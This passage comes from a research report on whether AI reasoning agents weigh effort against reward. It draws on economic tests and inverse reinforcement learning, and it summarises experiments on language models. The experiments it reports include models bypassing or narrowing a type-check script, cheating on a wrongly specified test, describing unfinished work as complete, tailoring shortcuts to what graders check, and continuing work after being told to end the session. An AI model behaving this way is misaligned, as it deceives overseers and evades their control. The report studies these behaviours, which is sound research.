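| MultiArith | 41.3 to 17.7 | 57% | 97.8% to 83.9% | 0.77 to 0.75 |
| SVAMP | 40.1 to 16.6 | 59% | 64.3% to 54.3% | 0.44 to 0.46 |

The model shortened its answers by about the same proportion on every benchmark. An agent that decided question by question whether reasoning was worthwhile would have shortened them by very different amounts. On GSM-Hard, the model would have done best to guess at once, because reasoning lowered its reward more than it raised it. On MultiArith, where it was nearly always right, it had little reason to cut so much, and its average reward fell slightly. A general tendency to write less fits this pattern better. The evidence is only suggestive,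 because the model was small and may not have recognised which questions it had little chance of getting right, and further training might have taught it to treat them differently.

Arora and Zanette's models did adjust how much they wrote to the question. Training with a penalty of α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on the easy GSM8K problems and 22% fewer on AIME than training without a penalty. This looks more like weighing effort against benefit, but a habit of stopping at the first complete answer would have a similar effect, because on easy problems the model reaches an answer early and, without the penalty, writes most of its tokens after that.

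Changing the effort setting is not a clean test either, because a model trained at several settings, like Inkling, may have learned a usual length for each. A more informative test would state the penalty for effort in a form that training never used, or change which steps are penalized. If tool calls carried a large penalty and reasoning carried none, an agent that weighed penalties should make fewer calls and reason more between them, whereas an agent with a habit of brevity would still write short traces.

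Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 struggled to keep to a token budget stated in the prompt. That looks like a habit of writing at length, but a model that tried to comply and could not count its own tokens would fail in the same way.

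## Whether an effort cost can be identified from behaviour

Data identify a quantity when one value of it fits them better than any other. An agent's token counts and accuracy on ordinary tasks do not identify its effort cost, even if we assume that the agent weighs effort against reward exactly according to R × p(n) − c × n.

### Two agents with the same record

Solving the formula requires a shape for p(n), the chance of success after n tokens. A convenient choice is

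p(n) = a × (1 − exp(−n/t))

where a is the success rate at unlimited effort and t sets how slowly success comes. An agent gets 63% of the way to a in t tokens, and 95% of the way in 3t. Each token adds less than the one before, so the agent should stop when the gain from another token, R × (a/t) × exp(−n/t), has fallen to c. Solving for n gives the best length:

n = t × ln(aR ÷ (ct))

If ct is larger than aR, even the first token is not worth its cost, and the agent should answer at once.

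The table compares two imaginary agents, with R set to 1. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from an experiment.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at unlimited effort (a) | 30% | 90% |
| Slowness of success (t) | 2,000 | 10,037 |
| Effort cost per token (c) | 0.0000333 | 0.0000665 |
| Tokens before stopping | about 3,000 | about 3,000 |
| Accuracy on stopping | 23% | 23% |
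| Accuracy if forced to 30,000 tokens | 30% | 85% |

Agent 1 is close to the limit of its ability. Agent 2 could get more than three times as many answers right, but it stops because success comes slowly and its effort cost per token is twice Agent 1's. An observer who knows only that both write about 3,000 tokens and get 23% right cannot tell them apart. Two measurements cannot determine three unknowns (a, t and the ratio of c to R), so many other agents would fit the same record.

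Cutting the traces short helps a little. If stopped at 1,000 tokens, Agent 1 would be right 12% of the time and Agent 2 only 9%. The observer would need about 700 attempts from each agent for that gap to reach twice its standard error. Even then, the observer could predict accuracy at 30,000 tokens only by trusting the assumed shape of the curve.

Raising the reward is more informative. In this model, doubling R adds t × ln 2 tokens to the best length, which is about 1,400 for Agent 1 and 7,000 for Agent 2. Accuracy rises to 27% for Agent 1 and 57% for Agent 2. An observer can therefore calculate t from the increase in length, and then use the original accuracy and length to calculate a and the ratio of c to R.

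An agent that writes 3,000 tokens out of habit would not write more for a larger reward. But an agent that weighs effort against reward may hardly write more either if t is small. With t at 100, doubling the reward adds only 69 tokens. A length that barely changes with the reward is therefore evidence of a habit only if the agent's accuracy was still rising when it stopped writing.

### A rise and fall from a constant cost

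In the same model, effort can rise and then fall as tasks get harder, even if the agent's ability and effort cost stay the same. Suppose a is fixed at 0.9, c at 0.0001 and R at 1, and harder tasks have a larger t, so that success takes longer but remains possible.

| Slowness of success (t) | Best length in tokens | Accuracy at that length | Accuracy if forced to 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
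| 500 | 1,445 | 85% | 90% |
| 2,000 | 3,008 | 70% | 90% |
| 3,311 | 3,311 | 57% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 2,939 | 40% | 90% |
| 7,000 | 1,759 | 20% | 89% |
| 9,000 | 0 | 0% | 87% |

On easy tasks, the agent writes more as t grows because it needs more tokens to get most of the available gain. On hard tasks, each token adds so little that fewer are worth their cost. The best length peaks at t = 3,311, where the two effects balance. At t = 9,000, the first token raises the chance of success by 0.0001, which equals its cost. The agent therefore gives up at once, although it could solve the task 87% of the time with 30,000 tokens.

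A constant cost is therefore enough to make token use rise and then fall, much as Shojaee and colleagues found on large puzzles. The match is loose, because here token use starts to fall while accuracy is still 57%.

### Three tests from economics

Economists have the same problem with people, who may misread a display because they can't see it any better or because they don't bother to look harder. Without assuming a particular cost curve, economists compare the same people's answers under different rewards and check whether any fixed limit on perception, or any cost of effort, could explain the pattern.

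The data are the shares of trials on which each answer occurred with each true state of the world. The tests use these shares to infer how much people must have known when they answered, which economists call their information. Caplin and Martin proposed one of the tests in 2015, and Caplin and Dean proposed another that year. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test for a fixed limit.

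NIAS, short for No Improving Action Switches, requires that people's choices fit the information they hold. Take every trial in problem i on which someone gave answer x. Replacing x with some other answer y on all of those trials should not raise the total payoff. If P_i(x, s) is the share of trials with answer x and true state s, and u_i(x, s) is the payoff, then

Σ P_i(x, s) × u_i(x, s) ≥ Σ P_i(x, s) × u_i(y, s)

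where both sums run over the true states.

The other two tests compare problems. Let V(i, j) be the expected payoff in problem i of a person who has the information they used in problem j and answers as well as it allows. NIS, or No Improving (Action or Attention) Switches, requires NIAS and, for every pair of problems,

V(i, i) ≥ V(i, j)

We should see this if people choose from a fixed set of feasible information. Whatever they learned in problem j was also available in problem i, so they should have used it there if it would have given a better result.

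NIAC, or No Improving Attention Cycles, is weaker. It allows people to pass up better information if getting it takes too much effort, but the total payoff must not rise when the problems swap information. For two problems, that means

V(1, 1) + V(2, 2) ≥ V(1, 2) + V(2, 1)

and the same must hold for longer cycles. People who satisfy NIAS and NIAC behave as though they acquire information at a cost.

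An experiment by Dean and Neligh shows the difference. Participants saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. The two cases were equally likely. A correct answer earned 5 points in problem 1 and 40 in problem 2, and each point was worth a 1% chance of a cash prize. The answers, pooled over all participants, were as follows.

| | 49 red balls | 51 red balls |
|---|---|---|
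| 5 points, answer "49" | 37% | 20% |
| 5 points, answer "51" | 13% | 30% |
| 40 points, answer "49" | 38% | 17% |
| 40 points, answer "51" | 12% | 33% |

NIAS holds, because each answer was right more often than wrong. Participants were right 67% of the time for 5 points and 71% of the time for 40. In the 5-point problem, the information they used was worth 0.67 × 5 = 3.35 points, but the information they used in the 40-point problem would have been worth 0.71 × 5 = 3.55, so NIS fails. In the 40-point problem, the information they used was worth 28.4 points, and the information from the 5-point problem would have been worth only 26.8. Swapping the information between the two problems would have gained 0.2 points in the first and lost 1.6 in the second, so NIAC holds.

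When every correct answer to a two-choice question like this one earns the same reward, NIS requires accuracy to be the same at every reward level, while NIAC requires only that accuracy does not fall as the reward rises.

### Which violations reveal a cost

Caplin and colleagues prove that data fit a fixed capacity limit if and only if they satisfy NIS. They also show that NIS implies both NIAS and NIAC, so any data that fit a capacity limit also fit a cost. A capacity limit is a cost that is zero for information within reach and infinite for everything else.

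An agent that satisfies NIS could be at its limit, or the cost of more effort could be too high for any of the rewards on offer to justify. Only data that break NIS but satisfy NIAS and NIAC point to a cost. If the data break NIAC, neither a limit nor a cost of information explains them. If they break NIAS, the agent is not making the best use of what it has learned.

The ball task also shows how much we can learn about the size of a cost. Let K1 and K2 be the costs, in points, of the information that participants used for 5 and 40 points. They preferred their own information in each problem, so

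3.35 − K1 ≥ 3.55 − K2 and 28.4 − K2 ≥ 26.8 − K1

These inequalities put K2 − K1 between 0.2 and 1.6 points. A fixed limit would make the difference zero, because both kinds of information were attainable, but the range excludes zero. The data cannot distinguish a difference of 0.3 from one of 1.5, however. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, therefore recommends estimating a set of possible utilities rather than a single one.

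Even an exact value for K2 − K1 would not determine the cost of higher accuracy. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) show how to build a cost function from inequalities like these. Setting K1 to 0 and K2 to 1, their construction gives the cost of reaching accuracy q as the larger of 5 × (q − 0.67) and 1 + 40 × (q − 0.71). At 90% accuracy, this is 8.6 points, which is a minimum because participants would have chosen 90% accuracy when the reward was 40 points if it had cost less. There is no maximum, so 90% accuracy could cost 9 points or be impossible. The participants could therefore have an effort cost below 71% and a capability limit just above it.

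### Results from people

Caplin and colleagues applied the tests to five tasks from earlier experiments, and NIAS held in the pooled data for all five. In the table, the largest gain is the most that participants could have added to their payoff by using the information they had at another reward level, as a share of the payoff for perfect answers.

| Task | Reward levels | NIAC | Evidence against a fixed limit | Largest gain |
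|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which ball colour is more common | 4 | Holds | Strong (p < 0.01) | 8.6% |
| How many of seven equations are correct | 2 | Holds | Weak (p = 0.38) | 1.6% |
| Which polygon is more common | 6 | Fails | Strong (p < 0.01) | 7% |
| How many dots are on the screen | 4 | Holds | Strong (p < 0.01) | 24% |
| How wide is the angle | 4 | Fails | Weak (p = 0.54) | 2% |

(Their summary gives 17% for the ball task, but the payoffs they report, 3.34 and 3.77 points out of 5, imply 8.6%.)

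People were clearly more accurate at counting dots and comparing colours when the reward was larger, so a fixed limit on perception does not explain their mistakes. Pooling the results across participants does little to weaken this conclusion, because average accuracy would not have changed with the reward if each person had a fixed limit. Pooling is a bigger problem for estimating the effort cost, because the average may not describe any individual.

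The NIAC violation on the polygon task is probably noise. Accuracy generally rose with the reward, from 63% for 1 point to 69% for 16, then fell to 68% for 32, but that drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

The angle task is harder to interpret. Participants had to say whether an angle was 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees, and their accuracy barely changed with the reward. Caplin and colleagues suggest that participants may have reached the limit of their perception even for small rewards. Alternatively, they may have been able to do better but not thought it worth the effort for any reward on offer. The data fit both explanations, as the theorem implies they must. The equations task also leaves the question open, because participants already got over 80% right for the smallest reward and had little room to improve.

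### Results from trained networks

Researchers can change a neural network's incentives by changing its loss function, the score it is trained to minimise. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, did this with CheXNeXt, a network that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. Only 1.3% of the 112,120 X-rays in the data were labelled as pneumonia, and developers often give such rare cases extra weight in the loss. Caplin and colleagues tried pneumonia weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, with the remainder on other cases. They trained the network 400 times at each weight and averaged its predictions.

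The network's predictions were consistent with NIAS. With a pneumonia weight of 0.99, the best score for an X-ray with a 1.3% chance of pneumonia is about 57%, and the network inflated its scores almost exactly as much as this weight requires. NIS failed, because training with a lower weight and then adjusting the scores gave lower losses, even when the researchers calculated those losses with a higher weight. The network could therefore have learned more from the X-rays than it did when trained with the higher weights. The results satisfied NIAC, so the network learned as though learning had a cost.

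In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they compared a weight of 99 to 1 with no weighting. On the X-rays, unweighted training with a later adjustment did better at every stage of training in every run, and it also did better with a different kind of network on a standard set of images. They explain that a heavy weight pushes all predictions up, so the network has less to gain from telling the cases apart.

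The network does the same amount of computation on every X-ray, so this is not evidence that it saves effort on them. The cost describes what the network learned in training, and Caplin and colleagues call it a pseudo-cost because it need not correspond to any real use of resources. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar term, "learning friction", to cover optimisation difficulties, deliberate restraints on complexity and limited capacity together. To learn about a reasoning agent's effort cost, a researcher has to vary the reward while the trained agent works on a task, without changing its weights.

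### When the agent's goal is unknown

The tests for people rest on the safe assumption that participants prefer a larger chance of winning money to a smaller one. An observer who cannot assume anything about an agent's goals can infer much less from its behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and limits, and the observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

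They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the behaviour that was observed.

Four different pairings of goal and planner would each lead the agent in the earlier example to open the same 11 of 80 files. The agent might want a full review but lose track of long lists. It might want only a report that looks complete, and plan perfectly for that. It might have no goal and a planner that always stops at 11, which is close to what this report calls a learned habit. Or it might want to avoid writing a report that looks complete, but always choose the actions that serve this goal worst.

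Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not reliably recover its planner and reward function. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Any adequate pair must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and absurd pairs contain little else. One such pair combines a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. A realistic account of the agent's biases and limits needs a longer program. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner minimise it instead of maximising it also leaves the behaviour unchanged, and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

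Watching the agent on more tasks doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, including when offered a higher reward or forced to continue. Experiments can rule out particular combinations of goal and limit only if the observer has already restricted which combinations to consider.

In a simpler version of the problem, R and c are both zero, so every length is equally good and anything the agent does is optimal. Krishnamurthy excludes such cases of constant utility by assuming that the agent strictly prefers more of what it is getting. He also discusses how a sensor could deliberately hide its utility from an observer, whereas all of these methods assume that the agent isn't shaping its behaviour to mislead.

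Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions, which concern the agent's goals or its rationality and cannot come from behaviour alone. Some of these assumptions are easy to justify, so the results are less pessimistic than they are sometimes taken to be. A developer knows the reward used in training, for example, and nobody seriously believes in a perfectly anti-rational planner. For reasoning agents, however, a plausible assumption about the goal, such as "it wants the user's task done", is often what is in dispute.

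### Fitting goals and limits together

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) sets out a general framework in which the researcher assumes some features of an agent and estimates others, such as its biases or the complexity of its decisions, from its behaviour.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, apply the idea to limited planning. They assume the agent uses a known algorithm that improves its answer step by step and can stop at any point. The number of steps is the agent's inference budget, which the observer cannot see. They search for the goals and the distribution of budgets that together make the observed actions most probable.

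An agent's goals can be distinguished from its planning budget if the tasks vary enough. Suppose an agent in a maze chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find, but settles for the blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to work out, though not longer. We can infer the agent's preference from the easy maze and how far it can plan from the hard one. The usual alternative, the Boltzmann model, treats mistakes as random noise that depends only on how much worse an option is. It cannot explain this switch, because the value of the orange star has not changed.

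Jacob and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. This was a best case, because the researchers generated the data with the same algorithm they fitted. The method predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to the estimated rewards, so even then the method recovered the agents' budgets more accurately than their rewards.

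The gains on human data were small. The method predicted 44.17% of chess moves when it grouped players by rating, compared with 43.77% for the best existing method. In a game where one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out, the method was slightly better than the alternative when it grouped players by skill and slightly worse when it grouped rounds by difficulty.

The estimated budgets are still informative, but they do not separate a limit from an effort cost. A chess player who considers 100 positions because the clock runs out gets the same estimated budget as one who stops at 100 because another is not worth the effort. The budgets in chess rose with the time allowed per move, which suggests a limit. They also rose with the strength of the opponent, which suggests that players chose to think harder in difficult games, but this may just reflect skill, since strong players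 tend to face strong opponents.

Krishnamurthy's monograph addresses a problem closer to that of a reasoning agent that stops too soon. It covers methods that use the point at which an agent stops gathering observations to estimate its costs of continuing and of stopping. These methods assume that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and stops at the best moment, and a learned habit would violate that assumption.

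### The data an experimenter needs

To identify an effort cost, an experimenter must first measure how success depends on effort. This means cutting the agent's traces at several lengths, forcing them past the point where the agent would have stopped, and recording accuracy each time. The experimenter should do this separately for each problem, or at least for groups of similar difficulty. If half the problems are easy and half are impossible, average accuracy levels off at 50%, which looks like a capability limit on every problem when only half have one.

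The agent must also face the same problems at several reward levels, preferably three or more, so that a steady rise in effort can be distinguished from noise. The tools, instructions, token limit and effort setting should stay the same throughout. Otherwise what the agent can do may change with the reward, and a failure of NIS would no longer be evidence against a fixed limit. The experimenter should record each answer alongside the correct one, because overall accuracy isn't enough when some mistakes are worse than others.

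Detecting small differences in accuracy requires a lot of data. In the ball task, 52 people each answered 50 questions at every reward level, which gave 2,600 answers per level. Even so, the difference between 67% and 71% accuracy was only moderately significant (p = 0.03).

A stated penalty per token would help to measure the agent's own cost per token, c. If the agent adds the penalty to c, a penalty equal to c doubles the total cost and shortens the best length by t × ln 2, unless that would take it below zero. For Agent 1, the best length would fall from about 3,000 tokens to 1,600. An experimenter who has already measured t can look for the penalty that shortens the length by this amount. That penalty equals c, in the same units as the stated reward.

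None of this works unless the stated rewards affect the agent's choices. Salamone et al. checked this in rats by giving some of them free access to both arms of the maze, and those rats still chose four pellets over two. A comparable check would let the agent choose between two equally easy questions, one worth 5 points and one worth 40. If it picks at random, we can't infer anything about its effort cost from a lack of response to rewards on harder questions.

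## Whether effort responds to reward

When the reward for a task changes but the task doesn't, an agent acting from habit should behave as before. An agent that weighs effort against reward should put in more effort when extra work would earn more. An agent at the limit of its ability might try for longer, but it won't succeed more often.

These predictions are harder to test on language models than on rats, because researchers usually change the reward by adding a sentence to the prompt. That sentence may also change how the model interprets the task, or the model may not treat the promised reward as a reward.

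### Quitting when there are many errors

In an August 2026 experiment, Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a programming model that works without a reasoning trace, worked on a small Python package. It had to add a marker file and write a script that checks the code for type errors, such as missing or inconsistent labels for the kind of data a function accepts. The script had to block any commit (a saved change) while errors remained. The model then had to commit its work, and its instructions included fixing any errors that came up.

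The package already contained type errors, so a script that actually checked for them would block the commit until the model fixed them. The model could also bypass the check, for example by deleting the script, or quit without committing. The experimenters set the number of errors to 10, 51 or 258 and ran the task 100 times at each level.

| Errors | Honest commits | Workaround commits | Quit without committing | Quit without attempting a repair | Median steps before quitting |
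|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 58 | 1 | 56 |
| 51 | 0 | 33 | 64 | 50 | 20 |
| 258 | 0 | 22 | 76 | 71 | 17 |

(Two or three runs at each level neither committed nor quit.)

The number of runs that quit rose only moderately, but far fewer of them tried to repair the code first. Nearly all did with 10 errors, typically for dozens of steps, and almost none did with 258. The median number of steps hardly fell between 51 and 258 errors, probably because it was already near the minimum. One run that attempted no repairs took 12 steps just to create the files, run the checker and try the commit.

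As the errors increased, the model did less of the task and often described the result as complete. In one run with 258 errors, it presented the blocked commit as proof that its script worked. Workarounds did not become more common as errors increased, so the model was not replacing honest work with cheating.

The experimenters stopped every run at 100 steps, which they say is too few to repair 258 errors. But the limit can't explain why the model quit, because the task instructions did not mention it and most of these runs ended long before reaching it.

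### A reflex or a response to the likely return

The experimenters think the model quit by reflex when it saw a high error count. The model ran the checker and received the details of every error, but never worked out how long the repairs would take. They concede that the count was a fair guide, since each error added roughly one line of work, but the model had not checked this.

The lack of an estimate is weak evidence for a reflex. A model without a reasoning trace can write an estimate only in its messages between steps, and it could respond to the likely return without writing one. A resource-rational agent might also use the error count as a rough guide to the work, because a careful estimate takes effort too.

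Quitting was sensible if only a complete repair counted. The model made an honest commit in 15 of the 100 runs with 10 errors, and many of the others failed after long attempts. Its chance of repairing all 258 errors was therefore close to zero. Even an agent that repaired each error 99% of the time would have only about a 7% chance of repairing them all. With so little chance of success, quitting at once is the best choice for an agent with any noticeable preference for saving effort.

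The experimenters then changed the stated grading but kept the 258 errors. In one version of the prompt, they promised full credit for a commit that passed the check and nothing for partial fixes. In the other, they promised a score equal to the share of errors fixed, even if no commit went through. They gave no actual reward in either case.

In 1 of 100 runs with all-or-nothing grading, the model began a repair that the checker could verify. With partial credit, it did so in 41. There were 12 workarounds in each condition. The original prompt, which did not mention grading, had produced 2 verified repairs, so the increase came from the promise of partial credit, not from the mention of grading.

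A reflex that depends only on the error count cannot explain this, because the count was the same. An agent that weighs the likely return would behave this way. With partial credit, each repair earns 1/258 of the reward, so the agent should start whenever that is worth more than the effort of one repair. The result also rules out the simplest form of inability, in which the model could not repair any of the errors.

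But the model did not behave like an agent with a constant penalty on effort. Such an agent should continue until it has fixed everything, for the same reason it should open all 80 files in the first section's example. Only 18 of the 41 partial-credit runs reached the step limit during repairs, so at least 23 ended for some other reason. Later errors may have been harder to fix, or the model may have had a habit of stopping after making some progress.

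In one run, the checker found only 1 of the 258 errors left after 43 steps, but the true number was probably much higher. The remaining error was a syntax error, which stops the checker from examining the rest of the code, and the model's final message mentioned errors throughout the code. Similar faults may have inflated the count of 41.

The promise of partial credit may also have clarified the task. It made fixing errors the measure of success, whereas the all-or-nothing version put more emphasis on the commit. At the end of one all-or-nothing run, the model claimed that repairing the existing errors was not required, even though the prompt had asked for it. A model that misunderstood the request would start repairing errors once the prompt made it clearer, even if the model never weighed reward against effort.

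An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by stating just as prominently that the user wants every possible error fixed, but offering no credit for it. They could also keep the partial credit and vary the number of points per error. A model that weighs reward against effort should fix more errors when each one earns more points, while a model that is only responding to clearer instructions would fix the same number regardless of the points.

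### All-or-nothing rewards and shortcuts

The type-error task comes from a larger investigation, also from August 2026, into why models take shortcuts that only look like completed work. It focused on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which does write a reasoning trace.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to write a function that recognises prime numbers and then run a script to submit it. One of the six tests wrongly required the function to say that 7 is not prime. The script, which the model could read, gave either a reward of 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise, or a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. A correct function therefore earned 0 under the first rule and 5/6 under the second. To earn the full reward under either rule, the model had to write a function that said 7 is not prime, which it usually recognised as wrong.

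DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more than ten times as often under the all-or-nothing rule as under the partial-credit rule. An agent that weighs rewards would be expected to do this, since cheating gained a full point under the first rule and only a sixth of a point under the second. But the amount of partial credit made little difference, and if anything the model cheated less when there was less of it. An agent that maximised its reward would cheat more as partial credit fell, because cheating would then gain more. The researchers conclude that the model distinguishes between total and partial failure. They also suspect, with low confidence, that some versions of the test looked like a trap.

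Cheating saved almost no work here, because a correct function takes only a few lines. The test therefore shows that the reward rule changed the model's behaviour, but not that it changed the model's effort.

The researchers' version of the type-error task is more relevant, because completing it without a shortcut took a lot of work. DeepSeek V4 Pro left the 258 errors unfixed in 69 of 100 runs, usually by writing a script that checked only the files in the current commit. Shortcuts became less common when the prompt said a grader would review the script. They fell more when the grader was a senior engineer than when it was a simple pattern-matching program.

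Each version repeated the requirement in nearly the same words, so clearer instructions do not explain the difference between graders. In its traces, the model also speculated about what each grader would check, often guessing that the pattern-matching program might look only for a particular command.

GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar pattern. The researchers told the model that a review would check whether the files existed, then extended the review to the files' contents, the full set of changes and the command history. The model took fewer shortcuts at each stage. This fits an agent that does the work when a shortcut is unlikely to pass review. But fewer shortcuts don't necessarily mean more honest repairs, since a model can also avoid a shortcut by quitting.

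### Models that work longer than they need to

The same investigation found behaviour that a general aversion to effort would not predict. The researchers asked Gemini 3.5 Flash for the value of a program setting, which it could find only by opening a chain of files, each leading to the next. It kept tracing the setting even when the chain was 100 files long.

In another test, models had to say what a computing environment was for. Gemini explored it for 13.6 steps on average, and once for 80, although a few steps would have been enough to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9 steps.

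The researchers also interrupted both models partway through a job to make a web dashboard faster. They told the models that the project had been dropped, that the system would delete their work that night and that they had nothing more to do. Both models often kept trying to reach the speed target. Gemini continued even when asked to end the session immediately.

A large effort cost per step is hard to reconcile with this behaviour, at least for these two models on these tasks. The results are weaker evidence about Qwen-3-Coder-30B, which is a different model. A model may also have a low effort cost for reading files and a high one for tedious repairs.

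The message that the project had been dropped resembles outcome devaluation in rats, because it removed the value of the result but left the task unchanged. The models that kept working may therefore have a learned habit of continuing, the opposite of a habit of brevity. The researchers lean towards a different explanation, an intrinsic interest in solving the problem, and cite a trace in which DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that it was very close to the target and would try one more thing. Training that rewarded finished tasks could have produced that sentence under either explanation.

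These results also fit Greenblatt's observation that models work hardest where success is easy to check. The dashboard had a measurable speed target, and the chain of files led to a definite answer.

### Promised money

Economists use simple, tedious tasks to study how people respond to pay. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight of these tasks, including adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving small Sudoku puzzles. They told the models in one prompt that there was no payment for performance, and in another that each correct answer would earn $0.50. In two further prompts, they repeated these conditions but told the model it was a human participant.

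Each model attempted each task 20 times under each prompt, for a total of 3,680 answers per prompt. The models got 68.1% right without payment and 68.6% right with it. When they had to act as human participants, the figure was 68.6% in both conditions. A rough calculation that treats the answers as independent puts the effect of payment in the first comparison between about −1 and +2 percentage points. (Some of the p-values in the paper are greater than 1, which is impossible, so the accuracy figures are a better guide.)

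Under a neutral prompt, the models averaged between 90% and 100% on four of the eight tasks, which left little room for extra effort to raise their scores. In the ball-counting experiment in the previous section, multiplying the reward by eight raised people's accuracy by four points. If payment had raised the models' accuracy by as much on the other four tasks, their overall average would have risen by only two points, which is near the limit of what the experiment could detect.

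On the hardest tasks, the models may have lacked the ability to score higher. They averaged 25% on Sudoku and 27% on counting zeros, and Belotti and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble reading the images and counting items in a large grid. If so, the models could have worked harder for the money without getting more answers right.

The token limit also makes the result harder to interpret. Belotti and colleagues set reasoning effort to high where they could, but capped each response at 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, and marked longer ones wrong. A model that reasoned more because of the payment could therefore have scored lower. The researchers recorded token counts but did not compare them between the prompts with and without payment, so they tested payment's effect on accuracy but not on effort.

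In reasoning models, the computation for each token may be roughly fixed, but the number of tokens varies with the problem, the effort setting and the wording of the prompt. So Belotti and colleagues are wrong about these models when they argue that language models have no effort to adjust because each query triggers a fixed computational process.

### Skipping questions without gaining points

Another study, small and informal, appears to show models avoiding work even when this cannot improve their score. An experimenter gave 20 very difficult puzzles to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A correct answer earned one point, and a wrong answer earned none. In one version, the models could also skip up to ten puzzles, which also earned no points.

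The models answered every question when skipping was not allowed, but most skipped two or three when it was. Skipping earned the same as a wrong answer, so a model trying to maximise its score should have attempted every question. The experimenter attributes the skipping to training that discourages wrong answers and produces a kind of tension when a model is unsure.

A preference for saving effort doesn't explain why the models skipped hard questions instead of guessing, since a guess takes hardly more effort than a skip and has some chance of earning a point. It might explain why they didn't make a serious attempt, which takes many tokens and rarely succeeds.

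A learned habit of declining uncertain questions is more plausible. The number of questions the models skipped changed with the number of skips on offer, so they may also have taken the offer as a hint to use some. Or they may have assumed that wrong answers carried a penalty, although the experimenter thinks this unlikely.

The evidence is thin because the experimenter ran the exercise more than 40 times but describes the results only in general terms. An untuned Llama model never skipped, and the experimenter takes this as a sign that later training causes the behaviour. But untuned models often don't follow instructions, so this one may have ignored the option to skip. The results also contrast with the Countdown experiment, in which models almost never declined a puzzle.

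### Whether a promised reward is a reward

A language model cannot spend $0.50, so its indifference to the offer is weak evidence of how it weighs effort. As suggested in the previous section, we can first check whether the agent picks the larger reward when two questions are equally easy.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* that a model can pass a similar check and still not work harder for the reward. They asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or numbers of lives saved. Each model's choices were consistent enough to produce a ranking of the outcomes, which correctly predicted 94% of the model's choices on held-out pairs.

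They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a competition. If a model won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other language models compared the results without knowing which outcome the writer had been offered. They preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A larger gap between the two outcomes made no difference either.

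The models were capable of better work than they produced when offered a highly ranked outcome. When Zhou and Ackerman added a passage stressing the importance of the competition and the need to perform well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. The passage made the failure reports about 66 words longer on average, while offering a higher-ranked outcome instead of a lower-ranked one added fewer than two. Offering a highly ranked outcome also gave no improvement over the prompt without the passage. Because the models had room to improve, this result is more informative than the one from Belotti and colleagues.

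Nahum and colleagues found a similar gap between choice and effort in older models. A promise of $1,000 made the models more likely to choose a task, but its effect on their work varied across models. A prefix that presented the money as a possible loss had a more consistent effect and led to longer answers. The models may have been responding to the stakes themselves, or the warning may have worked like an instruction to take the task seriously.

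Such instructions can affect people too. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a human experiment in which participants answered more accurately and took longer when the prompt stressed the task's importance. For a language model, however, the same words may be a request for longer and more polished writing. The encouraging line in the goal-directedness experiments is ambiguous in the same way.

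Some researchers have looked for rewards that might matter more to a model. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a test of risk-taking in which a model's winnings determine how many extra GPU cores it will receive for future tasks. Such a reward would matter to a model with goals beyond the current task, but only if the model believed the offer. In all the tests described here that promised money, credit or funded outcomes, the researchers changed only what the model read about the reward.

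Models seem to respond more to rules about which work counts than to the size of the reward. Partial credit changed how Qwen-3-Coder-30B approached the type errors, and DeepSeek V4 Pro responded to whether the reward was all-or-nothing, but not to the amount of partial credit. Promises of money and valued outcomes had little or no effect on quality. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly reports that, in its tests of manipulation, verbal incentives that restated an existing goal had little effect, unlike incentives built into the task's payoffs.

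This pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that models weigh effort against reward, because the size of the reward should matter if they did. It fits better with the idea that models use grading rules to work out what the user wants. However, these experiments used different models and tasks, and the type-error experiment didn't vary the number of points per repair.

A developer could make a stated reward more like the rats' food pellets by training a model on tasks where the number of points in the prompt sets the actual training reward. The developer could then change the points on new tasks. If the model's effort still did not change with the points, it would be harder to argue that this was because the points meant nothing to it.

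### The meaning of deliberate effort-saving

The reasons an agent gives in its reasoning trace may have little effect on what it does, so an agent's stating there that it is saving effort doesn't prove that it is doing so deliberately.

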